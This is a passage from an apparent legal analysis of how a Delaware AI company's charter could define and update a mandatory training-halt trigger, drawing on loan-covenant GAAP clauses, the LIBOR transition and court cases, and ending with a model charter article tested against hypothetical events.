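For the listed company, following the EU figure is slightly better. For the closely held company, the two options are almost equal, because founders who can amend the charter in two weeks can correct a mistake under either one. The choice of reference matters most where the charter is hard to amend. In the third column, managers control the updates. They revise the definition more often, but enough of their revisions are unwelcome that the fixed version is better. A Delaware court would probably reject an updating reference to the company's own framework, but the comparison would matter to a New Hampshire corporation.

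Some of these guesses have more evidence behind them than others. Published efficiency estimates make it nearly certain that a compute figure will be outdated within three years, so s is mainly a guess about whether the stockholders will act. The outside body's record helps in estimating r. In the first column, the updating reference is better only if r is above 20%, and the Commission's inaction since Larkfield's charter took effect is a reason to doubt that r is even that high. There is no comparable evidence for c. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework might count as an unwanted change, but founders could disagree about whether it was a loss or a sensible correction.

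The losses are the weakest inputs. Only the ratio of C to S affects the choice, and that ratio is a judgment about harms that have not happened. If the founders thought a loosening by outsiders was one and a half times as bad as a stale definition, the options in the first column would tie.

The table also leaves out unwanted tightening. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the Commission lowers its figure and forces a needless halt, and that such a halt causes a loss of 30 on the same scale. That adds 3 to the updating reference's expected loss and reduces its lead in the first column from 5 to 2.

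The result therefore depends heavily on whose losses are counted. Founders who wrote the trigger to protect the public would count harm to people outside the company. A stockholder who counted only Larkfield's own money would probably vote to delete the trigger. In the calculation, that stockholder might put S and C near zero and keep the 30 for a needless halt, which would favour the fixed reference in every column.

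## Clauses that combine a fixed definition with controlled updates

Larkfield's founders can copy a definition into the charter and also control which later versions replace it or apply alongside it. This is a middle option between a definition that never changes and one that outsiders can rewrite. Lenders and borrowers have written such clauses for decades, because loan agreements depend on accounting rules that an outside board keeps revising. Preferred stock has similar clauses, which were tested in 2023 when LIBOR, the interest rate that set many of its dividends, ceased to exist.

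### A fixed minimum alongside an updating definition

The simplest combination puts two conditions in the charter and requires a halt when a run meets either one. Suppose Larkfield's charter copies the figure of 10^25 FLOP from the EU's AI Act and also refers to the Act's figure as amended. The lower figure is always the limit. If the Commission raises its figure to 10^26, Larkfield still has to stop at 10^25, and if the Commission lowers it to 10^24, Larkfield has to stop there. The Commission can therefore tighten the trigger, but loosening it beyond the fixed limit requires the stockholders' approval.

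Directors can use the same design for capability levels. They apply both texts to the model, so they don't have to decide which is better. If OpenAI's charter had worked this way, a copy of the 2025 Critical cyber definition in it would have stopped Astra's training even if the company had weakened that level in August 2026. If OpenAI had instead added a level for models that take unauthorised actions during testing, that level would also have applied.

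The copied definition can also fail. If everyone comes to agree that it is wrong, it keeps stopping runs until the charter is amended. Anthropic, for example, came to believe that its 2023 threshold for autonomous replication was wrong. If the definition is too loose, as a compute figure becomes when training gets more efficient, the trigger tightens only if the outside body tightens its own figure. The directors must also keep applying the old definition, which is easy for a compute figure or a written description of an ability but may be impossible for a test that the evaluator no longer runs.

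### One-way updates and the problem of ranking

A one-way update rule keeps a single definition and accepts a later change only if it makes the trigger stricter. For a plain number, this rule differs from a fixed minimum when the outside body tightens its figure and later relaxes it.

| Event | EU figure as amended | Fixed minimum of 10^25 plus the EU figure | One-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter takes effect | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
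| Commission lowers its figure | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Commission raises it again | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 |

Under the one-way rule, if the outside body tightens the trigger, even by mistake, Larkfield would need a stockholder vote to return it to 10^25.

It is much harder to tell which version of a test is stricter when the change affects more than a number. A revised test is stricter than the old one only if it stops every run that the old one would have stopped, and at least one more. Suppose the EU lowered its threshold from 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP but no longer counted reinforcement learning. A run with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training alone would pass under the old rule and stop under the new one. A run with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of reinforcement learning would stop under the old rule and pass under the new one, so neither rule is stricter. METR's new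 suite likewise raised the estimates for some models and lowered them for others.

The 2019 change in lease accounting is a well-documented example. Many loan agreements cap a borrower's leverage, which is its debt divided by its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Under the old rules, a company that rented shops or aircraft on an ordinary "operating" lease recorded the rent as an expense and showed no debt. *Latest in European Leveraged Finance*, a bulletin from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, explains that an international standard called IFRS 16 ended this on 1 January 2019. Companies must now record a liability for the lease, and the rent no longer reduces their EBITDA, so both the debt and the EBITDA in the leverage ratio go up.

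The table applies the change to two invented companies, each paying rent of $25 million a year under a loan that caps leverage at 3.75.

| In millions of dollars | Company with long leases | Company with short leases |
|---|---|---|
| Debt before the change | 300 | 400 |
| EBITDA before the change | 100 | 100 |
| Leverage under the old rules | 3.0 (passes) | 4.0 (breaches) |
| Lease liability added to debt | 200 | 50 |
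| Rent added back to EBITDA | 25 | 25 |
| Leverage under the new rules | 500 / 125 = 4.0 (breaches) | 450 / 125 = 3.6 (passes) |

Neither company's business changed. Under the new rules, a company's leverage ratio rises if its lease liability divided by its annual rent is larger than its old leverage ratio, and falls if it is smaller. The first company's liability is eight times its rent and its old leverage was 3.0, so its ratio rose. The second company's liability is twice its rent and its old leverage was 4.0, so its ratio fell. Which set of rules is stricter therefore depends on the company.

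In practice leverage usually rose. Cleary Gottlieb quotes a PwC study of more than 3,000 listed companies, which estimated that debt would increase by about 22% and EBITDA by 13% across all sectors. A company with a debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 3.0 would move to about 3.2 and still pass. For retailers, the median increase in debt was 98%, while EBITDA rose by 41% at most. A retailer at 3.0 with those increases would reach 4.2 and breach.

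Larkfield could avoid ranking the tests in general by asking, for each run, which one would stop it sooner. But its directors would then be applying both tests to every run, which is the fixed minimum design with more paperwork. If two tests do have to be ranked, whoever ranks them controls the trigger, and managers could label any unwelcome revision "not stricter". Cleary Gottlieb describes a similar advantage that borrowers have negotiated in some recent loans, where "cherry-picking" provisions let them benefit from certain accounting changes without suffering from them. A one-way rule therefore suits little besides a single published number whose counting rules stay the same.

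### Delay and rejection: what lenders learned from frozen GAAP

Most lenders and borrowers don't rank accounting changes, but apply or exclude a change until they agree on how to handle it. American companies report under generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP, and Zhu (2020), in *The Treatment of Accounting Changes in Covenants and Debt Contracting Efficiency*, sorts loan agreements into three types. Under frozen GAAP, the borrower tests its covenants for the whole term with the rules in force when it signed the loan. Under floating GAAP, it uses whatever rules apply at the time. Under frozen-on-request GAAP, the current rules apply until the borrower or the lenders ask to keep the old ones.

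A 2016 Abbott Laboratories credit agreement, which Zhu reproduces, is an example of the third type. If an accounting change would affect a covenant and either side asks, the two sides must negotiate in good faith to preserve the covenant's original intent. Until they agree, the old rules govern the covenant, and Abbott must send its lenders a reconciliation of the results under both sets of rules. Under such a clause, the company with long leases would have asked for a freeze in 2019 and stayed at 3.0. The lenders to the company with short leases would have asked for one too, because a breach would not have shown up under the new rules.

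Frozen clauses seem to have worked when lease accounting changed. Jones Day's *New Accounting Standards* (2019) warned borrowers that they could inadvertently default. According to Moss Adams' *How Will the New Lease Accounting Standard Impact Loan Covenants?*, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the American standard-setter, had expected few such defaults, partly because many agreements already contained frozen or "semi-frozen" clauses. Some parties dealt with leases separately. A clause that Law Insider's *Common use of Changes in GAAP Clause in Contracts* found in 74 agreements keeps leases on the old accounting until the parties sign an amendment. Gordon, Wang and Zhao report in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that more than 90% of the loan contracts they studied don't count operating lease liabilities as debt.

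In Zhu's sample of 18,923 loan contracts, the share with frozen-on-request clauses rose from 7.4% in 1996 to 66.5% in 2017. Zhu also measured two kinds of covenant error. A false alarm was a breach by a company whose shares had beaten the market in that quarter and the one before, and a missed warning was a long gap between a crash in a company's share price and its next breach. Contracts with frozen-on-request clauses had fewer of both errors than frozen or floating ones, and the difference was larger when important accounting changes took effect. The published version, *Treatment of Accounting Changes and Covenant Violation Errors* (Zhu 2024), reaches the same conclusion.

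Companies chose their own clauses, so something about the companies that chose frozen-on-request GAAP could still explain part of the difference, although Zhu corrected for this statistically. Under those clauses, false alarms were not significantly rarer during the financial crisis, or when borrowers and lenders wanted opposite things from an accounting change. A halt trigger would come under pressure in similar circumstances.

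Larkfield could adapt the idea by providing that an evaluator's revised test applies after 90 days unless a named body rejects it. In a loan, each side has its own money at stake and watches for changes that hurt it. At Larkfield, the directors and many stockholders would gain from a looser test, so if the directors alone could reject revisions, they would probably reject only the stricter ones. The charter would have to give the same right to someone who wants the trigger to work, such as a trustee or a nonprofit that holds special stock, so that a revision takes effect only if neither side objects.

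*Contracting on GAAP Changes* (Christensen and Nikolaev, 2017) also found that loan contracts moved toward excluding future accounting changes between 1994 and 2012. The trend was stronger as standard-setters focused on relevance and international harmonisation, which may not be what lenders need from accounts. Borrowers who faced more uncertainty were more likely to accept future changes, but they also moved away from doing so faster than others. An AI evaluator that changes what it is trying to measure could lose companies' confidence in the same way.

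A freeze can also outlast its purpose. Cleary Gottlieb notes in its bulletin that loan agreements signed after January 2019 sometimes still contained the old lease language, which froze their accounting to a rule no longer in effect. The firm expected the gap between reported figures and covenant figures to keep growing. Borrowers also have to keep two sets of accounts. The reviewing body would need time and staff too, since by Zhu's count FASB alone issued an average of 16.7 updates a year between 2009 and 2018.

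Delaying updates so that a reviewing body can reject them first works best for evaluators' tests, because evaluators revise these often and mostly for technical reasons. It works much better if the evaluator publishes old and new results for the same models, as METR did for some models, so that the reviewing body can see what a revision changes before it takes effect.

### Adoption by an independent committee or trust

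Larkfield could reverse the default, as Congress did for pool drain covers, so that a new edition has no effect until an independent committee adopts it. The choice between the two designs depends on whether the founders worry more about an outdated trigger or an unwanted revision.

Letting a committee accept some changes and reject others suits capability levels, because developers tend to rewrite several at once. After Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, a committee at Larkfield could have adopted the improved definitions and kept the entry-level threshold for AI research. If it could only accept or reject the whole document, it would have had to give up one or the other.

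Control passes to the committee's members and to whoever appoints and pays them. An independent body may have little control in practice, as with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board only has to consult on changes to the safety policy. If Larkfield's board chose the committee, the directors could fill it with people who share their view of the risks. Even members who disagreed with the board would depend on the company's staff to explain what a revision meant. A committee that falls behind, as American agencies did with the technical standards they had borrowed, leaves Larkfield with a fixed reference.

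### Agreement of two sources out of three

With three sources, Larkfield's charter could require a halt when a model crosses the line under any two of them. For compute figures, the limit is then always the middle of the three. If the charter used a copied figure of 10^26, California's 10^26 and the EU's 10^25, the limit would be 10^26, and the Commission could not move it by changing its own figure.

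Requiring two of three evaluators to agree limits the effect of a single evaluator's mistake. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two miss a dangerous model is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. The chance that at least two raise a false alarm about a safe model is about 3%. If one evaluator's finding were enough to trigger a halt, only 0.8% of dangerous models would be missed, but false alarms would stop 27% of safe ones.

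Evaluators are unlikely to make independent errors, because they rely on the developer for access, often use similar tasks, and may all fail to test for a danger nobody has thought of. If they always made the same mistakes, three evaluators would be no better than one.

LIBOR was an attempt to get a reliable number from many sources that each had a reason to distort it. According to *Standard Chartered Plc v Guaranty Nominees Limited and Ors* (Flaux and Foxton, 2024), between 11 and 18 banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. If 15 answered, the compilers threw out the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the remaining seven. One dishonest bank could do little harm on its own, but some large banks rigged the rate by pressing others to report false figures (Bress, 2026, *Verthelyi v. PennyMac Mortgage Investment Trust*).

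Under a two-of-three rule, no single source controls the trigger, but any two together do. Larkfield's managers could also block a halt by refusing two of the three evaluators access. Even with full cooperation, the halt would have to wait for the second report, which may come weeks after the first. The rule suits yes-or-no findings, provided the founders can find three evaluators that don't share data, funding or methods.

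### Fallback orders and the end of LIBOR

A fallback order lists substitutes to use if the named standard disappears. The largest test of such clauses was the transition away from LIBOR, an interest rate that at its height appeared in more than $200 trillion of contracts. After the rigging scandals, British regulators set an end date, and the panel for the dollar rate stopped on 30 June 2023. The Federal Reserve chose SOFR as the US replacement, which reflects the actual cost of overnight loans backed by government bonds.

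The end of LIBOR was particularly awkward for fixed-to-floating preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend for some years and then one that moves with market rates. PennyMac Mortgage Investment Trust issued two series in 2017. Its charter documents set dividends of 8.125% and 8% a year until 2024, then LIBOR plus about 5.8 and 6 percentage points. If LIBOR was unavailable, PennyMac would ask banks for quotes. If too few answered, it would reuse the LIBOR figure from the previous dividend period, or if there was none, pay "the dividend rate in effect" in that period.

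LIBOR ended a year before the shares were due to switch to a floating rate. No banks were quoting rates, and no earlier period had used LIBOR, so PennyMac used the last substitute and announced in August 2023 that the original fixed rates would apply permanently. A shareholder, Roberto Verthelyi, sued. PennyMac Mortgage Investment Trust dates the case to 14 June 2024. He claimed that dividends based on SOFR would have been about 11.2% and 11.35%, and that the announcement had reduced the shares' value by $40 million.

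His case rested on a 2022 federal statute, the LIBOR Act. It puts a SOFR-based rate into any LIBOR contract that has no fallbacks, or whose fallbacks name neither a specific replacement nor a person with authority to choose one. It also cancels any fallback that depends on polling banks or on LIBOR itself. The trial court refused to dismiss the claim, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed on 19 August 2026. Bress wrote that the Act "closes gaps in contracts; it does not rewrite otherwise valid contracts," and held that a fixed dividend rate can be a replacement under the Act, even if the drafters had meant that rate only for temporary interruptions.

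The court sent the case back for any remaining arguments and left open whether PennyMac's last fallback is invalid because it is based on LIBOR. If the fallback is upheld, PennyMac's investors will have done worse than if the charter had contained no fallbacks, since the Act would then have given them a floating rate.

Morgan Stanley, like PennyMac, decided to keep the original fixed rates on some of its preferred shares. Its April 2023 announcement angered investors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley to Keep Some of Its Contentious Preferred Shares*. *Morgan Stanley's LIBOR Decision Raises Uncertainty* (2023), a commentary from a member of the Principal Financial Group, said the bank's reading of its terms surprised the market. freewritings.law's *Amending LIBOR-Based Preferred Securities* (2020) had already pointed out that terms that look back to the last available quote would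 in practice turn a floating dividend into a fixed one, and that an issuer would usually need the holders' votes to change them.

An English court dealt with similar terms differently. In 2006 Standard Chartered, a British bank, issued $750 million of preference shares whose dividends followed LIBOR from 2017. If the published rate was unavailable, the bank was to get quotes in London, then in New York, and finally use the LIBOR rate "in effect" shortly before the dividend period. When banks stopped quoting, the published rate and the London and New York substitutes all failed. Standard Chartered had proposed an amendment to its shareholders in January 2023, but it received only 67% of the votes cast, short of the 75% required.

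The bank then asked the court what to pay. The judges, Flaux and Foxton, read "in effect" as "in force", so the last substitute couldn't work once LIBOR had gone. They thought such fallbacks were meant for occasional interruptions. A group of investment funds argued that the bank should have to buy the shares back. The judges instead implied a term that dividends should follow a "reasonable alternative rate", because LIBOR was only a means of linking the dividend to the cost of borrowing. They refused to let the bank choose the rate and left the final decision on what was reasonable to the court.

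The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Bress was applying an American statute under which the parties' reasons for writing a fallback don't matter, while the English judges were interpreting the terms of the shares. Like the UK Supreme Court in the Lloyds notes case, the English judges went by a measure's purpose rather than its name.

Larkfield's fallback order could fail in each of these ways. If the charter named METR, then the UK AI Security Institute, then another evaluator, all three might depend on Larkfield for access, and management could disable them all by refusing it. If the last substitute were the evaluator's most recent result, a model that had never reached the threshold would count as safe forever, much as PennyMac's shares stayed at their first rate. The clause would also give control to whoever decides that a standard has disappeared. At PennyMac and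 Morgan Stanley, the issuer made that decision, and its reading saved it money in both cases.

Larkfield also couldn't count on Congress or a court to replace a standard that was withdrawn. Congress passed the LIBOR Act because a standard used in trillions of dollars of contracts was about to end, and it won't do the same for one company's halt trigger. A judge might imply a reasonable alternative test, but the English court had an unusually easy choice because regulators and banks had spent years developing SOFR, and the experts on both sides agreed on the best available substitute. If METR withdrew its time horizon tomorrow, there would be no comparable agreement on a replacement.

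Of the six designs, only a fallback order is meant for a standard that disappears, so Larkfield would want one alongside any of the others. It is most useful when the charter refers to an executive order, which a new president can revoke in a day, or to an evaluator, which can change its priorities or close.

### How the designs fit Delaware's distinction between facts and provisions

No court has ruled on any of these designs in a halt trigger. The positions in the table are inferences from section 102(d) and from Laster's reasoning in N-able.

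| Design | Likely position in Delaware | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum plus updating definition | Copied half valid; updating half depends on its source | The charter contains the copied half in full |
| One-way update rule | Probably valid for a public figure; doubtful if directors rank private tests | Comparing two numbers is close to finding a fact, but ranking tests means choosing which rule applies |
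| Delay and rejection | Open for an evaluator's definition; probably invalid for the company's own framework | A right to reject doesn't change who writes the text |
| Adoption by a committee | Doubtful if the committee can adopt new definitions | The committee would be changing the charter's terms without a stockholder vote |
| Two of three sources | Valid if each source answers a question stated in the charter | The statute counts determinations by any person or body as facts |
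| Fallback order | Each substitute depends on its source; doubtful if the board can pick a new one | Naming the substitutes in advance leaves less for the board to decide |

The fixed minimum is the safest because the directors would still have a duty to stop at the copied limit if a judge struck out the updating half.

Drafters can fix the committee design by limiting the committee to applying the charter's own definition, using whichever published test the committee finds most reliable. But the committee could then no longer correct the definition, which was the main reason for having a committee.

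Preferred stock offers some support for designs that rely on outside numbers. Delaware companies issued shares whose dividends followed LIBOR, and Cleary Gottlieb's *The Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* explains that the federal statute covers them. The share terms stated a formula, and a body in London supplied a constantly changing number, much as a charter might state a halt rule and take a compute figure from a regulator. The comparison is weaker where the outside body supplies a definition, because a definition determines what the directors look for as well as the amount.

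## Writing the clause and testing it against likely events

Larkfield's founders can combine three of these designs in one article of the charter: a fixed minimum, a yes-or-no finding by an evaluator and a fallback order. The draft below is an amendment that would replace their earlier triggers on 1 January 2027. Section 102(b)(1) of the Delaware Code lets a charter limit the powers of the corporation and its directors, as long as the limit isn't contrary to state law. The evaluators, Northgate and Calder, are invented because a real one would have to agree to the job first.

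> **9.1 Halt.** This Article is meant to keep the Corporation from training a model that has the Stated Capability, or one so large that nobody can be confident it will lack that capability. When a model meets a condition in section 9.2, the Corporation and every entity it controls shall stop training that model within 24 hours. They shall not train any other model that reuses its weights or learns from its outputs.
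>
> **9.2 Conditions.** A model meets a condition when (a) its Training Compute exceeds the Compute Limit, or (b) the latest answer under section 9.5 names it.
>
> **9.3 Compute Limit.** The Compute Limit is 10^25 floating-point operations or, if lower, the lowest figure for cumulative training computation in Article 51(2) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, or any provision that replaces it, as amended and published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The Corporation shall apply the figure in force on each day of training. If there is no such figure, the Compute Limit is 10^25. Training Compute means all operations used to pre-train the model, generate data for it, fine-tune it or train it by reinforcement learning, plus the Training Compute of any model whose weights it reuses.
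>
> **9.4 Stated Capability.** A model has the Stated Capability if, with suitable tools and without a person directing each step, it can find previously unknown security flaws in at least three Hardened Systems and use them to take control. A Hardened System is a widely used operating system, web browser or server program in its current version, with all published security updates. No change to any other document alters this definition.
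>
> **9.5 Evaluator.** On the first day of each quarter, the Corporation shall give Northgate a list of every model it is training or using and access to any model Northgate selects, and shall ask which models on the list have the Stated Capability. It shall do the same within two business days after its staff report that they cannot rule out the Stated Capability in a model. Northgate may use any tests. If Northgate does not deliver a signed answer to the Corporation's secretary within 30 days, the Corporation shall ask Calder on the same terms. If Calder does not answer within a further 30 days, every model on the list counts as named until either body answers. A body that changes its name remains the same body.
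>
> **9.6 Record.** Within two business days after a model meets a condition, the Board shall record the date and notify the stockholders. The halt does not depend on this record.
>
> **9.7 End.** The halt ends when the model no longer meets either condition, or when an amendment to this Article allows training to resume.
>
> **9.8 Documents.** The Corporation shall keep and publish every version of the provision in section 9.3 since 1 January 2027 and every answer under section 9.5.
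>
> **9.9 Changes.** Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting power may lower the figure of 10^25. Any other amendment to this Article requires two-thirds. If a court strikes out part of this Article, the rest remains in force.

### What the wording prevents

Section 9.1 covers related models because OpenAI could have argued that a future version of Astra was a different model. It covers entities that Larkfield controls so that managers can't move a run to a subsidiary. The purpose sentence would help a judge interpret an ambiguous reference, since it shows that the founders feared dangerous models and weren't just copying Europe's classification of large ones.

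The whole rule is in one document because N-able's rules on board size were spread across three, which caused confusion. The company's charter let its two main investors set the size of the board while they held at least 40% of the shares. Its bylaws started the board at seven and left later changes to the directors, and the stockholders' agreement fixed it at eight. In the opinion on the Delaware Courts website, Laster upheld the investors' power to set the number because the charter granted it. Larkfield would risk the same confusion if it put the halt in its charter, the restart terms in its safety framework and the deadlines in a contract with Northgate.

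Laster also explained how the 2024 law on governance agreements affects the wording. A promise in such an agreement is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter, but a general statement in the charter that the board manages the company no longer creates a conflict. If Larkfield's managers promised an investor uninterrupted training, an express charter duty to halt should defeat that promise, although no court has considered the point.

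**The compute limit.** The most detailed drafting advice comes from price-adjustment contracts, which have long relied on outside numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index (PPI) Guide for Price Adjustment* estimates that contracts worth trillions of dollars over their lifetimes follow the agency's producer price indexes. The agency tells drafters to cite an index by its exact title and code, to take the figure from the official source, and to avoid table numbers because they change. Crawford and Stewart (2012), in *Writing an escalation contract using the Consumer Price Index*, add that "the Consumer Price Index" isn't precise enough, since the agency publishes thousands of consumer price indexes every month. "The AI Act threshold" is ambiguous in the same way, though less so, because the Commission uses more than one compute figure. Section 9.3 therefore gives the regulation's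 number, the article and the official journal, and allows for renumbering.

The clause's dates also need careful wording. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that an index "as of September 30" could mean the August, September or October figure. Larkfield avoids this ambiguity by applying the figure in force on each day of training, so two runs of the same size have the same limit on any given day, even if they began at different times.

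The agency tells drafters to name the month of a base index but leave out its value, because it occasionally resets the scale, which makes the old value meaningless. The draft departs from this advice by including a number, 10^25 floating-point operations, which is safe because the unit stays the same every year. It includes no test score because scores behave more like an index, since METR's estimates for the same models changed when it changed its tasks.

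**The capability.** Section 9.4 requires "at least three" systems because "many" in OpenAI's definition is open to argument. Three is arbitrary, and a model that could take over only the two most widely used systems would fall outside the definition. The founders would accept that gap in exchange for a number that lawyers can't reinterpret.

**The evaluator.** Northgate can replace a test that models have outgrown, because the charter sets the question and leaves the method to the evaluator. Delaware courts were once suspicious of leaving such decisions to outsiders. In a 1994 case, the court ruled that directors had unlawfully given away their duty by setting a minimum merger price and letting a third party decide on anything higher. As Laster recounted in N-able, the legislature responded by letting a merger price depend on outside facts, including a person's determination. Section 102(d)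 uses nearly the same words for charters, which supports the draft's reliance on Northgate's answer.

The answer takes effect when it reaches the company's secretary, so managers can't postpone a halt by reviewing or blocking a published report. They also gain nothing by refusing access, because the company must also halt if neither evaluator answers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics offers a gentler model clause, in which the parties use the latest earlier figure if one is missing, and otherwise agree on a substitute. But a charter has no second party to bargain with, and reusing the last result kept PennyMac's dividends at their first rate. When the Bureau drops a consumer price index, it recommends moving to a broader one, for example from Pittsburgh to the whole Northeast (*What To Do if Your CPI Is Dropped From Publication*). No broader version of Northgate's answer exists, so the founders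 have to name another evaluator.

The silence rule can also halt a company that has done nothing wrong. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of missing its deadline in any quarter, and the two miss independently. Both miss in 1% of quarters, so over five years Larkfield has about an 18% chance of at least one needless halt. A third evaluator with the same record would reduce this to about 2%. If the evaluators tend to be busy at the same time, for instance when several developers release models together, these figures are higher. Larkfield should get a written commitment from each evaluator before the stockholders vote. The halt would end as soon as either evaluator answered.

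Two clauses from Anthropic's charters show why section 9.6 keeps the board's record separate from the halt. An older version, quoted by AI Lab Watch, started a period on the date when the board "determines that the Corporation has achieved $6 billion in Total Funds Raised." Under such wording, the company can pass $6 billion and the period still won't start until the directors make that determination. A newer provision leaves less to the directors. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days in the company that holds their special share. After the transition, Anthropic cancels that share and the employees' voting shares without payment. Anyone who can count the founders and the days can work out the result. The compute half of Larkfield's clause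 works the same way, given honest records.

A clear start date would also matter for directors' personal liability. A Delaware charter can protect directors from paying damages for many mistakes, but the Delaware Code excludes acts that are not in good faith or that involve intentional misconduct. A director who recorded that the limit had been passed and still let a run continue would probably struggle to rely on that protection, though this is an inference because no court has dealt with a halt trigger.

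**The end of the halt.** Section 9.7 has no exception for adequate safeguards. Such an exception would let Larkfield's managers end a halt as soon as it began, as OpenAI's framework would have allowed with Astra. The drawback for the founders is that a halt could outlast the danger if better safeguards arrive and the stockholders don't act.

### Fixed-only and updating-only versions

The founders could write something much shorter. A fixed-only version might read:

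> The Corporation shall stop training any model that (a) exceeds the figure in Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act as that article stood on 1 January 2027, or (b) Northgate finds, using edition 2 of its cyber tests, to be at the Critical level in the Corporation's Safety Framework dated 1 December 2026.

An updating-only version changes the references and nothing else:

> The Corporation shall stop training any model that (a) exceeds the figure in Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, as amended from time to time, or (b) Northgate finds, using its current cyber tests, to be at the Critical level in the Corporation's Safety Framework, as amended from time to time.

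The table applies the three versions to six events, one at a time, and assumes that the Critical level in December 2026 matches the definition in section 9.4. Each entry gives the result, then who decided it, then whether a court could tell from the text.

| Event | Full draft | Fixed-only | Updating-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU repeals Article 51(2), and Larkfield starts a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Halt at 10^25. The stockholders, at adoption. Yes | Halt at 10^25. The stockholders, at adoption. Yes, from the old article | No halt on a literal reading. EU legislators. No, since the text doesn't cover repeal |
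| The Commission raises its figure to 10^26, and Larkfield starts the same run | Halt at 10^25. The stockholders. Yes | Halt at 10^25. The stockholders. Yes | No halt. The Commission. Yes |
| Larkfield's managers drop the Critical level, and a model then meets the old definition | Halt. Northgate, using the charter's definition. Yes | Halt. Northgate, using the old framework. Only if someone kept a copy | No halt. Larkfield's managers. Only after ruling on whether the reference is valid |
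| Northgate replaces its tests, and a model that the old tests cleared now counts as Critical | Halt. Northgate. Yes | No halt. The stockholders, by fixing the edition. Yes | Halt. Northgate. Yes |
| Northgate closes, and a model reaches the capability | Halt. Calder, or the deadline if Calder is silent. Yes | No halt. Nobody. Doubtful, since a court might imply a substitute | No halt. Nobody. Doubtful, for the same reason |
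| A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP reaches the capability | Halt. Northgate. Yes | Halt only if Northgate can test it. Larkfield's managers, who control access. Yes, once Northgate reports | Same as fixed-only |

The draft produces a halt every time, partly because its author knew the six events in advance. When the Commission raises its figure, the draft holds Larkfield to 10^25 while competitors train models ten times larger. Some founders would want that, and others would consider it the trigger's main defect. In the fourth row, the draft gives Northgate as much power as the updating version does. The two versions differ mainly in the first, second, third and fifth rows, where the updating version has no fallback text.

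In the last row, the compute figure has no effect in any version, and the result depends on whether an evaluator sees the model. The two short versions don't require Larkfield to submit anything. Under the draft, a model that gained the capability on 2 July would go on the 1 October list, and Northgate would have until 31 October to answer, about four months after the capability appeared. Calder's turn could add another month. If Larkfield's own staff noticed the danger and reported it, the wait would be about a month, but that relies on reporting by the people whose project would be halted.

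All three versions would miss a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because neither the compute limit nor the cyber definition would apply. An updating reference to "any Critical level" in the framework might cover it if the managers had added a level for biological weapons, but letting them edit the trigger carries legal and practical risks. The founders could instead write a second definition, for biological weapons, into section 9.4.

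The text also can't settle every dispute about facts. Even with a clear limit of 10^25, a judge could need weeks to determine how much compute Larkfield had used.

### Signs of a badly drafted reference

Most of the faults are visible in the wording before anything has gone wrong:

- "The threshold in the EU AI Act" has no date and no mention of amendments, so a court must choose the version.
- "An independent evaluation finds the model unsafe" names no publisher. Managers can commission several evaluations and rely on the mildest, while a stockholder relies on the harshest.
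- "The Critical level in the company's safety framework, as amended" depends on a document that the company can edit, and a Delaware court would probably reject it.
- "A score above 50% on edition 2 of Northgate's tests" works only while Northgate still runs edition 2. The price statisticians have a comparable problem with narrow indexes: one for custom-made metal tanks went unpublished from July 2011 to September 2012.
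- "Any revision that is at least as strict" can't rank two versions when one catches some models and the other catches different ones.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics ends its guide with a similar list, which includes vague citations, ambiguous dates, missing successors and loose words such as "actual". The list doesn't cover documents that one side can edit. Price contracts rarely have that problem because neither the buyer nor the seller compiles the index, which the agency gives as one reason the indexes are popular. An AI developer that cites its own framework gives up this independence, which is the main advantage of an outside standard.

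Variant's *AI Governance*, advice from an investment firm, comes closer to Larkfield's situation. Variant wants the body that guards a developer's mission to be able to stop a release when a model passes a preset risk level, worded so that a court can check whether the model has passed it. It also warns against settling for a right to be consulted, since a board can listen and go ahead anyway. Larkfield's draft follows both points, but it halts training, which comes before release, and doesn't leave the halt to anyone's discretion. Practical Law's *Certificate of Incorporation (DE)* (2020) supplies model wording for two other parts of a public benefit corporation's charter, the election of public benefit status and the specific benefit the company will pursue. If Larkfield used this wording, the purpose in section 9.1 should match the specific benefit, so that a director couldn't use one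 to argue against the other.

Before adopting any wording, the founders could give it to two outsiders along with the public record for one real model and ask each whether the halt applies. If the outsiders disagree, the wording needs more work.

### Upkeep after adoption

Larkfield should save the outside texts on the day the clause takes effect, because their publishers may not keep them. In 1979 the Bureau of Labor Statistics recommended that contracts use price indexes as originally published. It now strongly discourages this, and its database doesn't hold the original figures, so anyone still bound by such a contract needs their own copies. Larkfield could leave a duplicate set with its outside lawyers, so that its managers don't hold the only one. It should also save Northgate's description of its methods each quarter. The draft doesn't depend on those methods, but stockholders would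 need the description to tell whether an answer changed because the model changed or because the test did.

When the EU amends its figure, the secretary should tell stockholders how the change affects the trigger. "The Commission has lowered its figure to 10^24, so our limit falls from 10^25 to 10^24 today" is more useful than a link to the official journal. Hogan Lovells' *Delaware court finds corporate charter cannot incorporate private agreement by reference* quotes the N-able court's concern for the "certainty and stability of the charter". Prompt notices address part of that concern when the reference is to a public figure, but they don't make an invalid reference valid.

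Directors who don't manage the training runs could check once a year whether both evaluators still do evaluations, whether any court has ruled on a similar clause, and how much efficiency has improved. They could then test the current text against the six events again. If Larkfield were listed and held its annual meeting in June, they would need to finish this review by February, since an amendment can take four months.

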